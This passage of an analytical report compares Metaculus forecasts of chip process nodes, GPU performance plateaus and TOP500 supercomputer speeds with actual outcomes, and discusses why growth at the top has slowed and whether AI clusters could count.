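Forecasters were even more confident about process names. In September 2024, in a companion question, DerMannOhneEigenschaften's *Will a Chinese fab achieve volume production at &lt;N nm nodes*, they gave a 98% chance to a Chinese process of 5 nanometres or less before 2030, and a 28% chance to one of 2 nanometres or less. By June 2026 the forecasts on Metaculus were 99% and 49%. A company can choose the name of its process, but density is harder to exaggerate. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* describes SMIC's N+3 process as significantly less scaled than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

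### Epoch AI's forecast of a plateau

In 2022, Epoch AI forecast when GPUs would stop getting faster if transistors could no longer shrink. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Of 21 candidate features, the researchers kept two, the process size *s* in nanometres and the number of cores *n*, and related them to a GPU's peak 32-bit speed *P*:

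$$\log P = a + b \log s + c \log n$$

The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from the data. Core count alone explained 94% of the variation in speed and process size alone explained 51%, but the two are closely related, since smaller transistors make room for more cores.

The researchers then extended the historical trends in both features until each reached a limit. They put most of their probability for the process-size limit between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. The other limit is the minimum number of transistors per core. The lowest number in the data was 600,000, while GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million, and the researchers expected the limit to lie between the two.

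They ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030. Designers can still divide the same transistors among more and simpler cores until 2033, after which speed stays flat. They forecast that speed would plateau starting between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s.

GPUs have already passed the bottom of that range. AMD's MI300X reached 163 teraFLOP/s in 2023, although it uses stacked dies, which the model leaves out. Nvidia's single-die RTX 5090 reached 105 teraFLOP/s in January 2025. This was only 27% more than the RTX 4090 offered in 2022, and most of the gain came from a 23% larger die, because transistor density had not improved. As the model implies, the GPU gained little speed without smaller transistors. Nvidia had stayed with an older class of process even though a denser one was on sale, so physical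 limits do not explain why the transistors were no smaller.

The predicted dates depend on another questionable assumption, that the name of a manufacturing process reflects the size of its transistors. Epoch AI used the names as "process size" in its data because they had closely followed the smallest dimension of a transistor up to 2021. According to PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap*, the research institute imec expects a "1-nanometre" process in 2029 and one below 0.2 nanometres by 2039, but true 10-nanometre features only around 2039. The names would therefore fall below Epoch AI's limit in the early 2030s, when real features could still shrink. The plateau could come later than the model suggests, provided that manufacturers can afford to continue.

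### Why price-performance can grow while density slows

Ordinary 32-bit speed rose by less than 20% between Nvidia's H100 of 2022 and the B200, while the 16-bit speed of their Tensor Cores more than doubled, from about 990 to 2,250 teraFLOP/s. Epoch AI's model excludes Tensor Cores, so it leaves out most of what AI companies were paying for.

Shortening a number format shrinks the multiplier more than proportionally, because a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant digits and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has eight, so a bfloat16 multiplier needs about a ninth of the area.

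Specialised circuits also save transistors. A general-purpose core fetches an instruction and its inputs for each small step, whereas a Tensor Core multiplies whole blocks of numbers with one instruction, leaving more of the chip for arithmetic. Epoch AI found in *Trends in machine learning hardware* that chips run roughly ten times as fast with short number formats and Tensor Cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

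Larger chips improve price-performance less than they improve speed. A GPU with twice the silicon may be twice as fast, but it also costs more to make. The buyer gains mainly when the manufacturer wastes less silicon by using smaller dies, or when one large GPU replaces two and saves on networking and other equipment.

The gains from shorter number formats will run out, because a 4-bit format can be halved only twice before it reaches a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize "Huang's law", a claim of very fast GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4. This comparison nearly doubles the apparent growth rate, and they consider it implausible that formats can keep shrinking.

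## Forecasts of the fastest supercomputer

Metaculus users have usually overestimated the speed of the top supercomputer, though their early errors were modest. The top speed has grown slowly since 2022, and the forecasts for 2030 now look unattainable.

### The first exaFLOP/s machine

In *When will the first exaflop performer appear?*, Greg (2017) asked when a machine would reach one exaFLOP/s. When forecasting closed at the end of 2018, the median forecast from 81 forecasters was August 19, 2020, 20 months away. The answer was May 30, 2022, 41 months after forecasting closed.

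Forecasters in 2018 could consult official schedules. China aimed to reach one exaFLOP/s in 2020, and the United States aimed to do so in 2021 with a machine called Aurora. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the list to pass one exaFLOP/s. Aurora did not do so until 2024.

Chinese machines may have reached exascale before Frontier. China stopped submitting its fastest systems to the TOP500 around 2021, after the US government put some Chinese supercomputing organizations on a trade blacklist. Two machines widely believed to be exascale, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, appeared only in scientific papers, according to Tom's Hardware. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said that Chinese researchers told him they weren't allowed to submit.

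The question resolved on the day the TOP500 published Frontier's Linpack score of 1.102 exaFLOP/s, so Metaculus evidently judged the question by 64-bit performance. Japan's Fugaku had scored 1.4 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision version of Linpack in June 2020. If Metaculus had used that version, the crowd would have been wrong by two months.

Forecasters did better on a later question about the speed of the top machine on the November 2022 list, which was part of the tournament that Prieto analyzed. Nearly two years ahead, the median forecast from 35 forecasters was 1.28 exaFLOP/s, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 1.02 to 1.49. Frontier still led the list, at 1.10 exaFLOP/s.

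### How one professional extrapolated

Metaculus recruited nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2% of its users to forecast alongside the public in its Our World in Data tournament. In *What will be the speed (in FLOPS) of the fastest supercomputer* (2022), both groups forecast the top speed in 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Our World in Data takes its speed figures from the TOP500's Linpack scores.

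One Pro's explanation, which Metaculus published almost in full, starts from Frontier's 1.1 exaFLOP/s in 2022 and applies a constant growth rate *g*:

$$\text{speed after } t \text{ years} = 1.1 \times g^{\,t}$$

The Pro used *g* = 1.53, the average from 2011 to 2022, for the median and *g* = 1.74, the average since 1993, for the 75th percentile.

| Year | Median (exaFLOP/s) | 75th percentile (exaFLOP/s) | Leader that November (exaFLOP/s) |
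|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.194 |
| 2025 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 1.809 |
| 2032 | 77 | 280 | |

The Pro preferred the slower rate because transistor density was improving more slowly than it used to, and then checked the choice against budgets. The Pro reasoned that if price-performance grows 1.35 times a year, spending must rise by about 20% a year for speed to grow 1.53 times a year, and by 40% for speed to grow 1.74 times. The Pro seems to have subtracted the growth rates instead of dividing them: 1.53/1.35 is 1.13 and 1.74/1.35 is 1.29, so spending would have to rise by 13% or 29%. Even 13% was too much to expect, because Frontier and its successor El Capitan each cost about \$600 million.

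Another Pro expected slightly less than two exaFLOP/s in 2023, reasoning that new machines need months of tuning. That forecast was also too high, since El Capitan didn't take the lead until November 2024.

The Pros forecast better from their knowledge of particular machines than from the growth rate. As a group, they correctly expected Aurora and El Capitan to be running at full capacity by 2025. They thought the next American generation was unlikely to be ready by then, because government projects tend to run late. They expected a comparable Chinese system by 2025, but none entered the list until June 2026. A forecaster who checked the announced machines would have found none close to 3.9 exaFLOP/s for 2025.

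For later dates, the Pros mostly assumed that exponential growth would continue. One gave a 20% chance of a zettaFLOP/s machine by 2032, which would require speed to almost double every year from 2022. Another allowed some chance that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips. One base case for 2122 was 10^42 FLOP/s, which is almost exactly what growth of 1.74 times a year for a century would produce.

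### Fifty exaFLOP/s by June 2030

The most informative open forecast is Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), which covers the fastest supercomputer on the June 2030 list. When it closed in March 2025, the median forecast among 53 forecasters was 49.9 exaFLOP/s, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 20.1 to 114 exaFLOP/s.

The TOP500 lists show how far there is to go.

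| List | Leader | Linpack score (exaFLOP/s) | 500th machine (petaFLOP/s) | Leader divided by 500th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Summit (US) | 0.144 | 0.87 | 164 |
| November 2020 | Fugaku (Japan) | 0.442 | 1.32 | 335 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 1.102 | 1.65 | 668 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan (US) | 1.742 | 2.31 | 754 |
| November 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 2.86 | 769 |

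From November 2026 to June 2030 is about 3.55 years, so the growth needed to reach the median is

$$g = \left(\frac{49.9}{2.198}\right)^{1/3.55} \approx 2.4 \text{ times a year}$$

Slower rates lead to much lower speeds.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Leader in June 2030 (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | June 2022 to November 2026 | 3.8 |
| 1.31 | November 2020 to November 2026 | 5.7 |
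| 1.53 | The Pro's median | 10 |
| 1.74 | The Pro's 75th percentile | 16 |
| 1.86 | Needed for the crowd's 25th percentile | 20.1 |
| 2.41 | Needed for the crowd's median | 49.9 |

The lowest rate is slightly biased downward because it starts just after Frontier had more than doubled the record. But even growth at the average rate since 1993 would leave the fastest supercomputer below the crowd's 25th percentile. The American plans that the Pros discussed in 2022, for machines five to ten times as powerful as Frontier by 2025–2030, would also fall below it, since ten times Frontier's score at the time is 11 exaFLOP/s.

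The forecast was reasonable when the question opened in January 2021. Fugaku led with 0.442 exaFLOP/s. Growth by a factor of 1.53 a year would have taken the leader to 26 exaFLOP/s by June 2030, and a factor of 1.74 would have taken it to 90. The crowd's median lies between the two. Forecasters don't seem to have revised it enough afterwards. At closing, the crowd still gave a 3.7% probability that the leader would be below 0.5 exaFLOP/s, although El Capitan had already scored 1.742. That outcome would have required El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora all to leave the list.

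### The rest of the list

Forecasts of the combined speed of all 500 machines have been more accurate. The Metaculus question *What will be the sum of the performance (in exaFLOPS)* covers several dates, and 136 people had taken part by December 2024.

| List | Forecasters | Median (exaFLOP/s) | Middle half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 92 | 3.17 | 2.90 to 3.76 | 2.80 |
| November 2021 | 36 | 4.07 | 3.44 to 4.68 | 3.04 |
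| November 2022 | 39 | 5.42 | 4.72 to 6.17 | 4.86 |

The November 2022 forecast is the "Metaculus prediction", and the others are community predictions. All three medians were too high, by between 12% and 34%. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate*, which had 26 forecasters, was also too high. It was that the total would grow by an average of 51% a year in the three years to November 2023, and the actual average was 38%.

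The medians for two later dates are 20.8 exaFLOP/s (middle half 14.3 to 32) and 78.4 exaFLOP/s (43.6 to 139). The dates are most likely in 2026 and 2030, since the medians would then imply steady growth of about 45% a year from the 2022 result. If the earlier date is November 2026, the forecast was very accurate, since the total on that month's TOP500 list is 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

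The total has therefore grown by about 42% a year since November 2022, far faster than the leader's score. The growth came mainly from large machines below the top. The tenth-fastest machine scored 46 petaFLOP/s in June 2022 and scores 435 now, while the score of the 500th machine has risen by only 13% a year. A total is also easier to forecast because it doesn't depend on when one laboratory finishes one machine.

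The crowd did badly at forecasting how many times faster the top supercomputer would be than the 500th. In Metaculus' *What will be Top500's #1 performing supercomputer as a multiple* (2018), 33 forecasters gave a median of 254 for 2030, with a middle half of 159 to 376 and a 7% chance of more than 500. The forecast looked sensible in 2018, when the ratio was about 170, but the ratio had been above 500 for more than two years when the question closed at the end of 2024. If LineShine is still the fastest in three years, the 500th machine will have to be three times as fast as the current one to bring the ratio down to 254.

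The medians for 2030 are also inconsistent with each other. If the fastest machine reaches 49.9 exaFLOP/s and is 254 times as fast as the 500th, the 500th must reach 197 petaFLOP/s, 69 times the current figure. All 500 machines would then total at least 148 exaFLOP/s, almost twice the crowd's median forecast of 78.4. Separate medians need not fit together exactly, but this gap is large. In 2022, one Pro had already noticed inconsistencies between Metaculus's supercomputer forecasts for 2030 and gave them less weight for that reason.

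### Why growth at the top has slowed

Electricity is one constraint. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from June, performs 73.3 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt, only 17% more than the record of 62.7 billion four years earlier. At 73.3 billion per watt, a machine with a Linpack score of 49.9 exaFLOP/s would draw about 680 megawatts, compared with 42 megawatts for LineShine and 30 for El Capitan.

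Efficiency has stalled partly because chipmakers now design for AI, which needs short number formats. CHIE-4, an AI cluster that SoftBank built from about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, runs at 6% of LineShine's speed on Linpack but 42% on the mixed-format test. The record on that test has risen from Fugaku's 1.4 exaFLOP/s in June 2020 to El Capitan's 16.7, a factor of about 1.5 a year. The Pro's growth rate was therefore roughly right for shorter formats.

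Governments pay for most of the leading machines, and they buy them one at a time, years in advance. A delay to a single project can therefore postpone the next record. El Capitan, for example, was due in 2023 and arrived a year late.

Export controls keep the best American chips out of China, and the blacklisting that came with them discouraged Chinese laboratories from publishing scores. But they also gave China a reason to develop its own processors, and LineShine runs entirely on these, without GPUs. Without LineShine, El Capitan would still lead with the 1.809 exaFLOP/s it recorded in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), and growth since June 2022 would have been 12% a year. Xinhua reports that China now has 18 machines on the list and the United States has 163.

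Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November 2026 list are new, the lowest number TOP500 has ever recorded. The fastest newcomer, South Korea's HANGANG, entered in twelfth place with 343 petaFLOP/s. ServerNews interprets the low number of new systems as a sign of a mature market. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects it with AI data centres, which are buying up new hardware. Shilov's explanation seems more convincing, since demand for the chips has been growing quickly.

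According to The Next Platform (2025), new machines on the November 2025 list added 1.48 exaFLOP/s of theoretical 64-bit speed. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would provide the same speed. xAI's Colossus cluster started up in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, about four times as many.

### Whether an AI cluster could count

Colossus could probably have topped the list. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, has 14,400 H100s and scores 561 petaFLOP/s, or 39 teraFLOP/s per chip. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would score 3.9 exaFLOP/s. Linpack runs less efficiently on larger machines, but Colossus would still beat LineShine even if it lost 40% of its speed. So the 64-bit test alone doesn't explain why AI clusters are missing from the list. Their owners have little to gain from taking them out of use to run Linpack, and may prefer not to publish what they have.

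The test is a bigger obstacle for the newest clusters. Nvidia's B300 performs 64-bit arithmetic at only about 1.3 teraFLOP/s, so half a million of them would have a theoretical peak of 0.65 exaFLOP/s, too little for the top five. Software can emulate 64-bit arithmetic using lower-precision formats, but it is unclear whether the TOP500 would accept a score achieved that way.

An AI cluster counts toward the June 2030 forecast, and those on the combined speed and the ratio, only if its owner submits a Linpack score. A surprise is possible. Epoch AI has estimated that the speed of the leading AI cluster, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, close to the 2.4-fold annual growth that the crowd's median now requires. The Our World in Data question also depends on the TOP500, but under the tournament's usual rules, Metaculus may switch to another credible source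 if Our World in Data stops publishing the series, and that source might include AI clusters.

The two questions on the first zettaFLOP/s machine are more open to interpretation, since their titles include neither a list nor a number format. On Metaculus in 2025, the median forecast was April 2034 for the "first zetta-FLOPS performer" and November 2036 for "zettascale computing", with 30 forecasters each. The middle 50% of forecasts ran from February 2030 to September 2038 for the first question and from April 2033 to January 2041 for the second. These ranges overlap so much that the gap between the medians may come from differences between two small groups of forecasters. In 2022, a median from 22 forecasters was late 2038, close to the date implied by growth of 1.53 times a year. Forecasters moved to earlier dates while the TOP500 leader was falling behind that rate, which suggests that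 they had AI clusters in mind.

On the "first performer" question, the crowd gave a 25% chance to a zettaFLOP/s machine by February 2030. But it gave only a 5.8% chance that the TOP500 leader would exceed half a zettaFLOP/s in June 2030. The two forecasts are consistent only if a machine outside the list, or one using shorter number formats, can count as the first.

The choice of format changes the answer enormously. These are the numbers of B200 chips needed for a theoretical peak of one zettaFLOP/s:

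| Number format | Speed per chip (teraFLOP/s) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 40 | 25 million |
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 440,000 |
| 4-bit | 9,000 | 110,000 |

AI companies already run clusters with more than 110,000 comparable chips and have announced sites with more than 440,000, so a machine has either reached a zettaFLOP/s in a short number format or will very soon. That may not count, because Metaculus waited for Frontier's Linpack score to resolve the exaFLOP/s question, although Fugaku had passed one exaFLOP/s in mixed formats two years earlier. If the administrators apply the same standard again and the top Linpack score grows from LineShine's by a factor of 1.53 a year, the first zettaFLOP/s machine would arrive in 2041.
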